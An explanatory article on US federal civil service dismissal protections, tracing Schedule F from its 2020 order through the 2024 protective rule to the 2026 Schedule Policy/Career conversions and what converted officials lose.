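# Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career: making career officials easier to fire, and what replacing them with AI would add

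## How US law protects career officials from dismissal

Schedule F, known since 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career, is a category of US federal jobs whose holders lose legal protections against dismissal that most civil servants have. These protections cover career officials, who are hired on merit and normally stay when the president changes. They do not cover political appointees, whom an administration chooses and who expect to leave with it. About 4,000 of the roughly two million federal civilian employees are political appointees.

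### From the spoils system to the 1978 Act

Until 1883, the party that won a presidential election rewarded its supporters with federal jobs, and officials kept those jobs by doing favours for party leaders. Incompetence, graft and theft were common under this spoils system, according to *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), a history of civil service law by the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that now hears federal employees' appeals. *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (2026), by the law professor Handler, describes how presidents also traded appointments for votes on legislation, which gave members of Congress power over the executive branch. In 1881 a disappointed office seeker assassinated President James Garfield, and Congress passed the Pendleton Act two years later.

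The Pendleton Act was mainly about hiring. It required competitive examinations for a set of "classified" jobs and created a Civil Service Commission to run the examinations. These jobs were at first about 10 per cent of the workforce, but presidents could add to them, and by 1932 merit rules governed about 80 per cent of civilian positions, according to Government Executive's *Historical Roots* (1999). The Act also forbade dismissals for political reasons. However, it set no procedure for dismissals, so a supervisor could fire someone over politics simply by not disclosing the motive. In 1897 President William McKinley ordered that removals from examined positions have just cause and follow written charges, but abuses continued.

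Senator Robert La Follette collected examples of them. In one, an agency fired a recently promoted employee who had told the press about working conditions that had already killed four people. The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 put McKinley's rule into statute. The government could remove a classified civil servant only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of said service", and had to give the employee written reasons and time to answer them. The Act also protected officials who gave Congress evidence of wrongdoing in their agencies. It did not require a hearing, and nobody outside the agency could judge whether the cause was good enough. In 1937 the Civil Service Commission was still telling agencies that neither it nor the courts would review that question.

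The idea of an entrenched bureaucracy is newer than the merit system. Handler dates enforceable job protection to the 1930s at the earliest and finds it widespread only in the 1950s. Veterans gained a right of appeal to the Commission in 1944, but agencies often ignored its rulings until Congress made them binding in 1948. Handler argues that the loyalty programme, the McCarthy-era search for communists in government, ended up strengthening civil servants' rights. The Commission wanted to look fair, so it developed rules on notice, legal counsel and evidence for loyalty hearings, and the courts began holding agencies to their own procedures. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the dismissal of the diplomat John Service because the State Department had broken its own rules. Handler also acknowledges that many officials resigned rather than face questions about their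 beliefs. In 1962, President John F. Kennedy extended the veterans' appeal rights to everyone in the competitive service.

By the 1970s the system was a patchwork that satisfied neither managers nor staff. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 replaced most of it, with the aim, in the words of a Senate report, of letting agencies hire and fire "more easily, but for the right reasons". The Act abolished the Civil Service Commission, which had both managed the workforce and judged its appeals, and gave its work to separate bodies:

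- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) writes the rules for the federal civil service and advises the president on it.
- The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears employees' appeals against dismissal and other serious penalties.
- The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) investigates retaliation and other forbidden treatment of employees.

MSPB and OSC have both grown weaker since 2025. *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (Wagner, 2026) reports one of the more recent changes, in which four regulations move several kinds of appeal from MSPB to OPM. This partly undoes the 1978 separation of the two agencies.

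The Constitution sets a minimum procedure for dismissing officials whose jobs are protected by statute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Service Reform Act*, a law that allows dismissal only for cause or unacceptable performance gives the employee a property interest in the job, and the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process. In the leading case, the Cleveland Board of Education had dismissed James Loudermill for concealing a grand larceny conviction, without first letting him respond. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a government may choose to employ people at will, but that once it requires cause for dismissal, it must tell employees the charge and give them a chance to answer before dismissing them. An official whose job never had such protection has no property interest in it for the Fifth Amendment to protect.

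### The three services

How much protection an official has depends first on which part of the workforce the job belongs to.

Most civilian jobs are in the competitive service, where applicants compete under the standard merit-hiring rules. The excepted service covers jobs exempt from those rules, many of them listed in lettered schedules. Schedule A, for example, includes lawyers, chaplains and others for whom an examination makes little sense. Some whole agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, are also in the excepted service. The exemption concerns hiring and does not by itself make employees easy to fire. In 1988, a Supreme Court decision left many excepted employees with no way to challenge a wrongful suspension. Congress then gave most of them the same appeal rights as competitive-service employees, after a trial period that usually lasts two years. It excluded some groups,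 including people in jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Schedule F relies on this exclusion.

The Senior Executive Service, created by the 1978 Act, sits above both. Its members run programmes and offices just below the top presidential appointees, and rank above GS-15, the highest grade of the main federal pay scale, the General Schedule. About half of its posts are open only to career officials. Either a career official or an appointee can fill the rest, but appointees may hold no more than 10 per cent of all positions in the service. An agency can remove a career senior executive for misconduct, neglect of duty, malfeasance or refusing a reassignment, and the executive can then appeal to MSPB. An executive removed for poor performance gets only an informal hearing, and the agency can complete the removal before the hearing takes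 place.

Political appointees hold positions in these categories. In 2020 the government listed about 1,100 positions that needed Senate confirmation and about 350 that the president could fill without it. About 720 more were non-career posts in the Senior Executive Service, and nearly 1,600 were in Schedule C, the part of the excepted service for confidential and policy aides to other appointees. None of these appointees has the protection described next.

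### An ordinary dismissal, step by step

Suppose a supervisor believes that a budget analyst has filed false travel claims. The analyst is in the competitive service and has finished her probationary period. To dismiss her, the agency would use chapter 75 of title 5 of the US Code, which governs dismissals for misconduct.

1. **Notice.** The agency gives her at least 30 days' written notice, with the specific reasons for the proposed removal. It can shorten this period if it has reasonable cause to believe that she has committed a crime punishable by imprisonment.
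2. **Reply.** She has at least seven days to answer, orally and in writing, and can submit affidavits and documents. She can bring a lawyer at her own expense.
3. **Decision.** The agency issues a written decision with its reasons. If it decides to remove her, her pay stops when the removal takes effect, whether or not she appeals.
4. **Appeal.** She can take the case to MSPB, where the agency has to prove its charge by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the charge is more likely true than not.

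Besides proving the charge, the agency must show that dismissal was within "tolerable limits of reasonableness", meaning not clearly excessive for what the analyst did. Since *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), agencies and MSPB have judged this by the 12 Douglas factors, which include the seriousness of the offence and the employee's past record. The analyst can also win by showing that the agency made a harmful procedural error, acted for a forbidden reason or otherwise broke the law, but she bears the burden of proof on these points. If she wins outright, MSPB can order the agency to reinstate her with back pay. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit can review MSPB's decisions.

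In July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management and the Merit Systems Protection Board proposed replacing the Douglas factors, which the board itself created, with a looser "totality of the circumstances" test (*Promoting Employee Accountability*, 2026). They argued that managers had come to treat all 12 factors as a compulsory checklist. *Trump wants to scrap a key framework for federal employee discipline* (Wagner, 2026) reports that practitioners dispute that the factors are too restrictive.

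### Dismissal for poor performance

Suppose instead that the analyst is honest but bad at her job. The agency could still use chapter 75, or it could use chapter 43, which Congress wrote specifically for poor performance. Chapter 43 requires the agency to give her more help before dismissing her than chapter 75 does, but its decision then receives less scrutiny.

Under chapter 43, the agency must give her assistance and a reasonable opportunity to bring her work up to standard before it proposes to dismiss her. If she fails, it sends her a 30-day notice that identifies specific instances of unacceptable work and the critical elements of her job that they concern. She can reply, and an official more senior than the one who proposed the removal normally has to agree to it. On appeal, the agency needs only "substantial evidence", a lower standard than preponderance. This means that a reasonable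 person could have reached the agency's conclusion, even if others would disagree. If MSPB upholds the finding of poor performance, it cannot reduce the dismissal to a lesser penalty.

Managers seldom use chapter 43, although its cases are in principle easier for an agency to win. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted only 280 dismissals under chapter 43 in 2013, and found that dismissing a poor performer could take six months to a year, sometimes longer. The Office of Personnel Management and Merit Systems Protection Board cite these figures in support of their 2026 proposal, which would generally limit the improvement period to 30 days and require agencies to propose removal by default. They blame the present rules for leaving "reasonable opportunity" undefined, saying that managers wait to be safe because they cannot know how long a period an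 administrative judge will later consider reasonable.

The Merit Systems Protection Board took a different view in 2015. It pointed out that the law lets an agency remove an employee 30 days after proposing to, and that much of the remaining delay comes from agencies' own choices, such as investigating thoroughly before bringing a charge or allowing extra time for a reply. It also challenged the belief that firing a federal employee is impossible, counting more than 77,000 full-time permanent employees discharged for performance or conduct between fiscal years 2000 and 2014, a little over 5,000 a year. That total includes people still on probation, most of whom an agency can dismiss without any of the steps above. It therefore shows that dismissal is possible, but not whether the procedure is too slow for employees who have its full protection.

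### Forbidden reasons, and who polices them

Chapters 75 and 43 set out how an agency can dismiss someone. A separate list in title 5, the prohibited personnel practices, bars certain reasons and methods in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. For example, an agency may not discriminate by race, sex or political affiliation, or pressure employees into political activity. It also may not retaliate against whistleblowers or punish an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking the law.

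An employee who suspects such a practice can complain to OSC, which investigates and can seek a remedy from the agency or from MSPB. OSC can also ask MSPB to suspend a dismissal while OSC investigates. Otherwise, the employee goes unpaid while waiting for an appeal. OSC made only 65 such requests between fiscal years 2004 and 2014, about six a year, and MSPB granted 86 per cent of them.

A 2014 MSPB case shows how these protections work together. An airport screener at the Transportation Security Administration told a senior manager about conduct by his immediate supervisor that he reasonably believed endangered aviation safety. The supervisor learned of this the same day and, a few days later, reported the screener for inattention to his duties. The agency dismissed the screener. After exhausting his remedies at OSC, he took his case to MSPB, which found that other screeners had kept their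 jobs after similar offences and ordered the agency to cancel his removal. Whistleblowers can sometimes take this route even when they have no right to an ordinary appeal. For example, MSPB has accepted jurisdiction over a retaliation claim from a temporary employee in the excepted service.

### Gatekeepers

The government cannot easily act without some officials, so their job security matters to other people too. A gatekeeper is an official whose signature, advice or work a government action requires, and who can therefore delay, expose or block it.

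For example, before the Treasury pays an agency's bill, a certifying officer, typically a career official in that agency, has to sign off on the payment's legality, and federal law makes the officer personally liable for money wrongly paid out. If a political appointee wants to pay a contractor from a fund that Congress set aside for something else, the certifying officer can ask for the legal basis in writing, request a ruling from the head of the Government Accountability Office, report the matter to the agency's inspector general, or decline to sign. A refusal does not always stop the payment, because the appointee may find someone else with authority to certify it, but it delays the payment and leaves a record. To fire the officer over it under chapter 75, the agency would have to put a charge in writing, wait out the notice period and be ready to prove the charge to MSPB, where the officer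 could argue that the agency's real reason was the refusal to break the law.

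## The 2020 order, its rescission and the 2024 rule against its return

### A clause in section 7511

Schedule F depends on an exclusion in chapter 75 of title 5. Section 7511 (*Definitions; application*, U.S. Code, 2022) lists the employees who do not get the chapter's protections against dismissal, including people in jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character". The president decides whether a job has this character if he exempted it from the competitive service, and OPM decides if it made the exemption. If Congress exempted the job by statute, either the president or the head of the agency can decide.

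In 1990, Congress first gave the president the power to decide whether the phrase applies to jobs that he himself exempted. The same Act gave most excepted-service employees their appeal rights. Before 2020, the government applied the phrase to political appointees, according to OPM's *Upholding Civil Service Protections and Merit System Principles* (2024). These were typically in Schedule C, which President Dwight Eisenhower created in 1953. Whether Congress meant to limit the phrase to appointees is now a question for the courts.

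In January 2019 James Sherk, an official on the White House Domestic Policy Council, read the section differently. Axios' *Trump's revenge* (2022) bases its account on interviews with more than two dozen people, most of them anonymous. President Donald Trump's appointees had talked since early 2017 about enlarging the group of officials they could replace, but legal and bureaucratic delays had held them up. Sherk believed that career officials in several agencies were sabotaging the president's policies. He was not a lawyer, but he began reading title 5 on Cornell Law School's website to find a way to dismiss them. He noticed that section 7511 describes the character of a job and does not mention political appointment. He concluded that nothing prevented the president from putting career officials in the same category.

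Sherk sent the idea to a lawyer in the White House Counsel's Office, and a small group of appointees and government lawyers finished a draft by late spring. They showed paper copies to senior appointees at a few agencies and told them not to discuss it with career staff. Some of these appointees worried that the order would cause unrest when their agencies already had a heavy workload, so the group decided to wait until 2020. The pandemic then delayed it further. Trump signed the order on 21 October 2020, two weeks before the election.

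By then the White House also saw the order as a way to remove disloyal officials. After the Senate acquitted Trump in his first impeachment trial in February 2020, he put a former aide, John McEntee, in charge of the Presidential Personnel Office and told him to remove such officials. McEntee's office asked officials in a questionnaire which part of Trump's campaign message had most appealed to them. Axios reports that McEntee heard about the planned order that summer. By late 2020 he also had lists of top officials to fire and hire in a second term.

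### What Executive Order 13957 required

The 2020 order, the White House's *Creating Schedule F in the Excepted Service*, gives poor performance as its reason and does not mention loyalty. It cites a 2016 survey in which less than a quarter of federal employees thought their agency dealt effectively with poor performers, and adds that only a quarter of supervisors were confident they could remove one. Both figures describe the federal workforce in general. The order's only evidence about policy-related jobs is that unnamed senior officials had reported long delays and substandard work, for example in drafting regulations.

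The order created Schedule F for jobs that met the description in section 7511 but whose holders did not normally leave when the president changed. That second condition separated it from Schedule C, whose members expect to resign when a new president arrives. Agencies could fill Schedule F jobs without a competitive examination and dismiss employees in them without following chapter 75. The order did not cover the Senior Executive Service.

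No list of jobs came with the order. Each agency head had to review the agency's workforce and give "particular consideration" to jobs whose duties included any of the following:

- taking a substantive part in developing or advocating policy, especially by drafting regulations or guidance;
- supervising attorneys;
- exercising substantial discretion over how the agency uses its legal powers;
- viewing, circulating or otherwise working with non-public policy proposals, while either working regularly with an appointee paid at least at the GS-13 level or belonging to the agency's executive secretariat;
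- negotiating with unions on the agency's behalf.

The fourth item covers lower-ranking staff than the others. An assistant who circulates draft regulations for an appointee could meet it without influencing their content. The list was only a guide, so an agency head could leave out a job that matched it or propose one that did not.

Agencies had 90 days for a preliminary review, which put the deadline at 19 January 2021, the day before the next inauguration. They had until 19 May to finish the review and would then repeat it every year. For most jobs, the agency head had to petition OPM and explain in writing why each belonged in Schedule F. If a statute had already exempted a job from the competitive service, the agency head could make the decision alone and publish it.

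The order also told agencies to write their own rules protecting Schedule F employees from prohibited personnel practices, such as dismissal for a forbidden reason. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) review *Agency Responses and Perspectives on Former Executive Order* (2022), these employees might have had to take a complaint to the agency that had dismissed them instead of to OSC. OSC officials told GAO that they still expected some cases from Schedule F employees and would have handled them as usual.

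### What the agencies did before the inauguration

Fifteen agencies had told OPM about their plans by the January deadline. GAO obtained their letters and draft lists, which differed widely.

| Agency | Share listed for Schedule F | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 415 of about 610 employees (68%) | OPM approved the list |
| International Boundary and Water Commission | 5 of 234 employees (2%) | Petition awaiting a decision |
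| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | More than half of positions | Draft |
| Environmental Protection Agency, Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Federal Trade Commission, OPM | About 10% of positions or less | Drafts |
| Treasury, National Endowment for the Humanities | None | Preliminary review |
| Six others, including the National Archives and the National Labor Relations Board | None | Decided not to petition |

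OMB, the White House's budget office, moved fastest. Axios reports that its director, Russell Vought, wanted to show what Schedule F could do even though Trump had lost the election. A former OPM official told GAO that the administration wanted OMB to set an example for other agencies. OMB sent petitions on 20 November and 5 January that together listed 140 types of position. Three days after the second petition, OPM approved 136 of them and rejected the other four, which were for trainees. Axios had reported that Vought proposed to convert 88 per cent of OMB's workforce, but GAO's figure, which comes from the petitions, is lower.

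About 87 per cent of the 415 employees were at GS-13 or above, although the list went down to GS-9. Three-quarters worked in programme examination, digital services or policy analysis. Including digital services shows how broadly an agency could define a policy job. But one person GAO interviewed argued that OMB was a poor guide to the rest of the government, because few other agencies exist mainly to advise the president on policy.

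The Boundary and Water Commission, which applies water and boundary treaties with Mexico, took a narrower approach, choosing five people at the equivalent of GS-15 in administration, engineering, human resources and legal work. Its officials said they wanted to hire faster for remote border offices, have staff the commissioner trusted to carry out decisions, and remove poor performers more quickly.

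Some of the variation came from disagreement within agencies about what the criteria meant. At one agency, the chief human capital officer, its head of personnel, concluded that only senior managers qualified. The agency's leaders told the officer to look again, and the second list included lower grades.

The low numbers elsewhere may be due to timing as much as to the criteria. Environmental Protection Agency officials told GAO they lacked the time to finish, did not know whether the order would survive the change of president, and expected staff to be upset if they learned of a petition. The Treasury reported that a preliminary review had found no suitable jobs among its 96,000 employees. Ron Sanders, who had resigned as chair of the Federal Salary Council over Schedule F, called the agencies' responses "token compliance" in Nextgov's *Few agencies sought Schedule F conversions* (2021),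 and thought the agencies were trying not to commit themselves either way. The lists are therefore weak evidence of how many jobs a determined administration would have converted. Of the 14 former officials, academics, union representatives and others GAO interviewed, between seven and ten thought the criteria could cover hundreds of thousands of employees. A few expected a much smaller number.

No agency moved anyone into Schedule F. Even at OMB, where OPM had approved the list of positions, the office responsible for the paperwork was busy preparing for the new administration. It had not yet notified supervisors or updated personnel records when the new leadership stopped the process on 20 January.

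This left open whether employees would keep their competitive-service status after their jobs moved to Schedule F. Agencies had asked OPM, which had recorded the question as "under consideration". MSPB officials told GAO that employees who lost their appeal rights through such a move might have had a constitutional due process claim.

### Rescission, and plans for a second attempt

On 22 January 2021 President Joe Biden revoked the order through Executive Order 14003, the White House's *Protecting the Federal Workforce* (2021), which required OPM to stop processing petitions and agencies to withdraw any steps they had taken. The new order called Schedule F unnecessary and a threat to the merit principles behind the Pendleton Act. But a later president could revoke Biden's order just as easily, and bills to block Schedule F by statute did not pass.

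Sherk moved to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, where he kept arguing for the policy. In July 2022 Axios reported that people close to Trump expected him to revive Schedule F if he won in 2024, and that its designers thought it could cover about 50,000 officials, more than ten times the number of political appointees.

Meanwhile, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank where Sherk had once worked, was leading Project 2025, a coalition that prepared policies and staff for the next Republican administration. The project's policy plan came out in April 2023. ABC News' *Conservative-backed group is creating a list of federal workers* reported in June 2024 that the project had proposed bringing back Schedule F.

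Project 2025 also built a database of people who wanted to work in that administration. The project's director, Paul Dans, imagined it as a "conservative LinkedIn", according to ProPublica. In his sketches, a candidate's file showed her occupation, the conservative organisation that had suggested her and the agencies considering her. Applicants also filled in a questionnaire about their views. The Bulwark's *The Trump Admin Appointees Who Love Buchanan and Bukele* describes leaked answers that appear to show which books and thinkers some later appointees admired.

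ProPublica reported in August 2024 that the database had more than 10,000 candidates vetted for loyalty to Trump's cause, while Fortune (2024) put the total at nearly 20,000 people. Either number far exceeds the 4,000 or so political posts, so a president who wanted to replace thousands of career officials would have had names to start from. The size of the database does not prove that Project 2025 meant its recruits to replace career officials, because an administration needs several candidates for each post it fills. Heritage also gave $100,000 to the American Accountability Foundation, which was compiling a list of federal workers it suspected would resist Trump's plans. ABC News noted that the group would not necessarily recommend firing them.

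Dans left Heritage in August 2024, but the foundation said that it would continue to vet résumés.

### How the 2024 rule protected officials

The Biden administration tried to make a second Schedule F harder to use. In December 2022 the National Treasury Employees Union, which represents staff in 35 agencies, petitioned OPM to write a regulation. OPM proposed one in September 2023 and received 4,097 comments, about two-thirds of them in favour. More than 95 per cent of the opposing comments were copies of four form letters. OPM published the final rule on 9 April 2024, and it took effect a month later.

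The rule's main provision let employees who had earned protection against dismissal keep it if their agency moved them or their jobs into another part of the workforce against their will, an issue OPM had left open in 2020. They could lose it only by voluntarily taking a job that did not carry it. OPM relied partly on *Roth v. Brownell* (1954), in which a federal appeals court held that an employee kept his appeal rights after the government moved his job out of the competitive service.

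OPM also defined the phrase in section 7511 to cover only jobs "exclusively associated with a noncareer political appointment", whose holders had no expectation of staying beyond the administration that appointed them. The definition protected future employees as well as current ones. If a career official retired, her successor would still be in a career job and could earn the same protection after a trial period.

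Finally, the rule set a procedure for moving jobs. Programme examiners at OMB made up much of the 2020 list. Under the original order, once OMB had processed an examiner's conversion, it could have dismissed her without a written charge or an appeal to MSPB. Under the 2024 rule, OMB would have had to explain the move to OPM, provide its personnel chief's certification that the move was consistent with merit principles, and get the OPM director's approval. It would then have had to give her 30 days' written notice and tell her that she kept her rights. If OMB claimed that she had lost them, she could have appealed to MSPB at once. To dismiss her later, OMB would still have had to use chapter 75 or chapter 43.

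OPM wrote that it took no position on whether the 2020 order was lawful. Under the rule, a president could still create a new schedule and exempt its jobs from competitive hiring, but the exemption would no longer make the people in those jobs easier to fire.

### Why it could only delay a successor

OPM issued the 2024 rule as a regulation, so a later OPM, under a director appointed by the president, could repeal it the same way. On the day OPM announced the rule, Sherk told Bogardus (2024), in *Can Biden protect the civil service from Trump?*, that a new administration would have to repeal it before Schedule F could work, but that this would slow the plan "only by six months to a year".

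The estimate assumed that OPM would follow the usual procedure of proposing the repeal, taking public comments, responding to them and publishing a final rule. PBS News' *New rule strengthening federal job protections could counter Trump promises* reported that OPM would also have to explain in detail why the new policy was better, which would give opponents grounds to sue. Government Executive (2024) described a faster route, an interim final rule, which could take effect immediately.

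Trump won the 2024 election and brought Sherk back to the Domestic Policy Council. He reinstated the 2020 order on his first day in office, renaming the category Schedule Policy/Career. OPM proposed repealing the 2024 protections in April 2025 and issued the final repeal in February 2026, just over a year after the inauguration. The first conversions followed in June. The 2024 rule probably does not explain the whole delay, since agencies were also listing the jobs to convert.

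## How a job is converted and what its holder loses

### The order of January 2025

Executive Order 14171 (Federal Register, 2025) revives the 2020 order under a new name. The 2020 order's stated reason was poor performance, and the new order adds that career employees had resisted and undermined their leaders' policies. It calls such cases numerous and well documented but gives no examples.

Under the expanded guide for picking jobs, agencies should also consider anyone who supervises a Schedule Policy/Career employee, directly or indirectly, and any job whose duties OPM's director thinks appropriate for the schedule. If an agency converts a policy analyst's job, for example, it should also consider the jobs of the analyst's branch chief and the chief's boss, whatever their own duties are. The Senior Executive Service remains outside the schedule.

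The order could not repeal the 2024 rule, but it immediately suspended the rule's definition limiting policy-influencing jobs to political appointees and its procedure for moving jobs. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), explains in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* that the president could nullify regulations that relied on authority the president had delegated. The order did not suspend the rule's main provision, which let employees keep the protection they had earned. OPM had to repeal that provision through the usual procedure.

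The order also restarted the 90-day deadline for agencies' first reviews by treating its own date, 20 January 2025, as the date of the 2020 order. A week later OPM told agencies to begin the reviews and submit petitions by 20 April, though it accepted petitions after that date too.

### The rule that cleared the way

OPM proposed its new rule on 23 April 2025 and took comments for 45 days. It received about 40,500, roughly ten times as many as the 2024 rule drew. By its own count, 94 per cent opposed the proposal and 5 per cent supported it. OPM published the final version, *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), in February 2026, and it took effect on 9 March.

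An official's protections come from separate parts of title 5, so the government had to remove them separately. Section 7511 excludes holders of policy-influencing jobs from chapter 75, and the rule deletes the 2024 provisions that prevented this. Congress let OPM make exclusions from chapter 43, on poor performance, by regulation. The rule excludes every policy-influencing job in the excepted service from that chapter's dismissal procedure, but converted employees still get performance plans and appraisals. The law on prohibited personnel practices, such as retaliation against whistleblowers, separately excludes jobs exempted because of their policy-influencing character, so OSC can no longer seek a remedy for converted employees.

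Under the rule, a converted employee also keeps her competitive status, an issue OPM had left "under consideration" in 2020. This status lets her move to a competitive-service job later without competing again. But it does not protect her from dismissal while she holds the converted job, because she is not in the competitive service during that time.

The rule did not convert any jobs by itself. Kupor told agencies to keep treating employees as before until the president issued an order placing specific jobs in the schedule.

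### Why the president makes the placement

Under the 2020 order, an agency petitioned OPM to convert jobs, and OPM decided. Under the amended order, the agency still reviews its jobs at least once a year and sends OPM a petition with a written explanation, but OPM only makes a recommendation to the president, who decides.

Section 7511 permits either arrangement, and neither of Trump's two later orders gives a reason for the change. The change has clear advantages for the administration, some of which OPM's *Questions and Answers on Schedule Policy/Career Final Regulations* (2026) describes. Unions cannot file a grievance over a placement, because the president is not a party to their contracts. They cannot negotiate exemptions either, because the law lets them bargain over agency policies but not presidential decisions. Employees cannot appeal to MSPB, because OPM repealed the regulation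 that would have allowed it.

The president's signature may also help the government in court. People usually challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that this Act does not cover the president's own decisions. OPM's rule can still be challenged under the Act, and several unions and advocacy groups have sued.

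An agency that wants to take a job out of the schedule has to petition OPM, which passes a recommendation to the president. In June 2026 the president deleted the provision of the 2020 order that had let agency heads decide alone about some jobs.

### The order of June 2026

Trump placed the first jobs in Schedule Policy/Career on 3 June 2026 through Executive Order 14410, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, which lists them in a 229-page appendix. In the order, he determined that these jobs have a policy-influencing character and that good administration therefore requires exempting them from the competitive service.

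The placements took effect on the day the order was signed. Agencies had seven days to notify the employees and update their records. In the memo *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Kupor (2026) instructed agencies to date every conversion 3 June. An official could therefore have been removable at will for up to a week before her agency told her, and longer if the agency missed the deadline. The conversion did not require her consent. If she refused to sign an acknowledgement, the agency recorded that it had notified her.

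The appendix lists position descriptions rather than individual employees. A position description sets out a job's duties, and several employees can share one. In answers sent to agencies in late June, OPM (2026) explained that an employee had moved only if the title, agency and description number of her job all matched an entry in the appendix. Some descriptions covered both policy jobs and other work. The agency was supposed to coordinate with OPM to put employees whose duties differed from the listed job under another description.

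Because the schedule covers jobs by position description, it can also grow without another agency petition to OPM or a new order from the president. If an agency hires five more people under a listed description, all five are at-will from their first day.

### Who moved

Kupor told reporters that the order covered about 8,000 employees and that 97 per cent of the positions were at GS-15 or above. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure because the appendix identifies jobs by codes that agencies use internally (Defense One, 2026).

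In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Bednar (2026) built a dataset from the appendix and counted more than 4,800 positions at 54 major agencies. If Kupor's total is right, each position has fewer than two employees on average. Defense has the most positions, followed by Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce. FedAgent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* lists over 1,600 position codes for Defense, 571 for Homeland Security, 400 for Health and Human Services and 117 for Justice.

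Larger agencies generally have more positions on the list, but OMB has 137 with only 518 employees, while the Department of Agriculture has 81 with more than 74,000. Bednar concludes that some agencies converted at least a quarter of their staff, and OMB's share may be much higher. OMB's 2020 list had 136 types of position and covered about two-thirds of the office. The two lists may not count positions in quite the same way, but their similar totals suggest that OMB's plans changed little in five years. OMB also accounts for most of the converted employees at GS-13 and GS-14.

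The job titles suggest that the administration was interested in management at least as much as in policy. "Supervisory", "manager" and "director" are among their most common words. Many of the jobs concern procurement, budgets or human resources, and the list also includes a significant number of attorneys. Bednar, who opposes the schedule, argues that control over such posts makes it easier to direct the daily work of other career employees. He also found epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and could not tell from the appendix what policy they influence. An agency may have converted only some of the people who hold a listed title. The Justice Department employs more than 10,000 attorneys, which exceeds the total number of people converted across the government.

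### Why 8,000 and not 50,000

OPM had originally estimated that the schedule would cover about 50,000 people. The June order converted fewer, but adding them to the 4,000 or so political appointees still roughly tripled the group of officials an administration can dismiss at will. With 50,000 conversions, that group would have grown more than thirteenfold.

Bednar thinks the administration converted few jobs at first because of the lawsuits. Judges will have to decide what "policy-influencing" means, and the phrase fits senior supervisors more easily than junior analysts. A favourable ruling on the first group would make it easier to convert others. This is plausible, but a list designed only to win in court would probably have left out epidemiologists and human resources specialists. OPM may also have kept the number down by telling agencies to wait for further instructions before converting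 jobs under their own statutory personnel systems, which excluded some jobs regardless of their influence on policy.

An official said no further moves were planned, FedAgent reported in June. But by August, agencies were preparing for a reported second round, according to Government Executive's *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (2026). The State Department had gone furthest in public. Its wider search for jobs to convert was still at an early stage, according to *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026), though one employee said it was "moving relatively fast". The search extends to GS-13 and GS-14, according to FedManager's *State Department Expands Schedule Policy/Career Push as Other Agencies Could Follow*. The federal government has many more employees at these grades than at GS-15, so a similar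 search across all agencies could bring the total much closer to the original estimate.

OPM recommends that agencies tell applicants when a job is at-will. The Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026) searched the government's recruitment site for these notices and, on 12 August, found 137 advertisements for jobs that would or might be in the schedule. Some of the jobs were uncertain because agencies were warning applicants about conversions that the president had not yet made. The search would also have missed any agency that left the notice out.

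In July, more than 50 Democratic lawmakers demanded more information about the conversions. Wagner (2026) reported in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that the administration's scant public documentation had made their scope hard to establish. The appendix shows which position descriptions moved, but not how many people work under each or why the agency thought the job influenced policy. Agencies had to give their reasons in their petitions, and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests that people overseeing the schedule ask for the written justification for each position.

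No second placement order is publicly known as of early December 2026.

### What changes for one official

One example is a GS-15 supervisor who runs a team of regulatory analysts and has been in the competitive service for 12 years. Her position description is in the appendix. When her job is converted, her salary, health insurance, pension and the layoff rules that apply to her stay the same. The table shows what happens to the other terms of her job.

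| | Before conversion | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of dismissal | At least 30 days in most cases, with specific reasons and at least seven days to reply | No right to notice, although OPM advises agencies to give some unless the misconduct is serious |
| Cause | Misconduct or poor performance that the agency can support with evidence | Any reason consistent with the agency's mission, except a forbidden one |
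| Appeal to MSPB | Yes, with reinstatement and back pay possible | None |
| Complaint of whistleblower retaliation | OSC investigates, and the case can go to MSPB | The agency's general counsel investigates and decides |
| Severance pay | Not after dismissal for misconduct or poor performance; otherwise possible | The same, but the reason in the agency's dismissal notice settles which rule applies |
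| Bonuses | Ordinary awards, and possibly retention pay or student loan repayment | Ordinary awards from a separate pool and a planned presidential award, but no new retention pay or loan repayment |
| Hiring her successor | Standard competitive procedures, with preference for veterans | Public notice, a job-related assessment and selection on merit, with preference for veterans, under a procedure the agency can design |

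Order 14410 denies severance pay to a Schedule Policy/Career employee if her agency gives misconduct or unacceptable performance as the reason for her dismissal in a written notice. Federal employees dismissed on those grounds were already ineligible for severance pay, but they could contest the charge before the Merit Systems Protection Board. A Schedule Policy/Career employee cannot, so she can lose her severance pay as well as her job because of the reason her agency gives.

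The order also offers employees in the schedule bonuses and awards in return. Agencies must set aside a separate bonus pool for them, and OPM must create a presidential award programme. The people who can dismiss these employees, or those people's superiors, also decide who gets the money in both cases.

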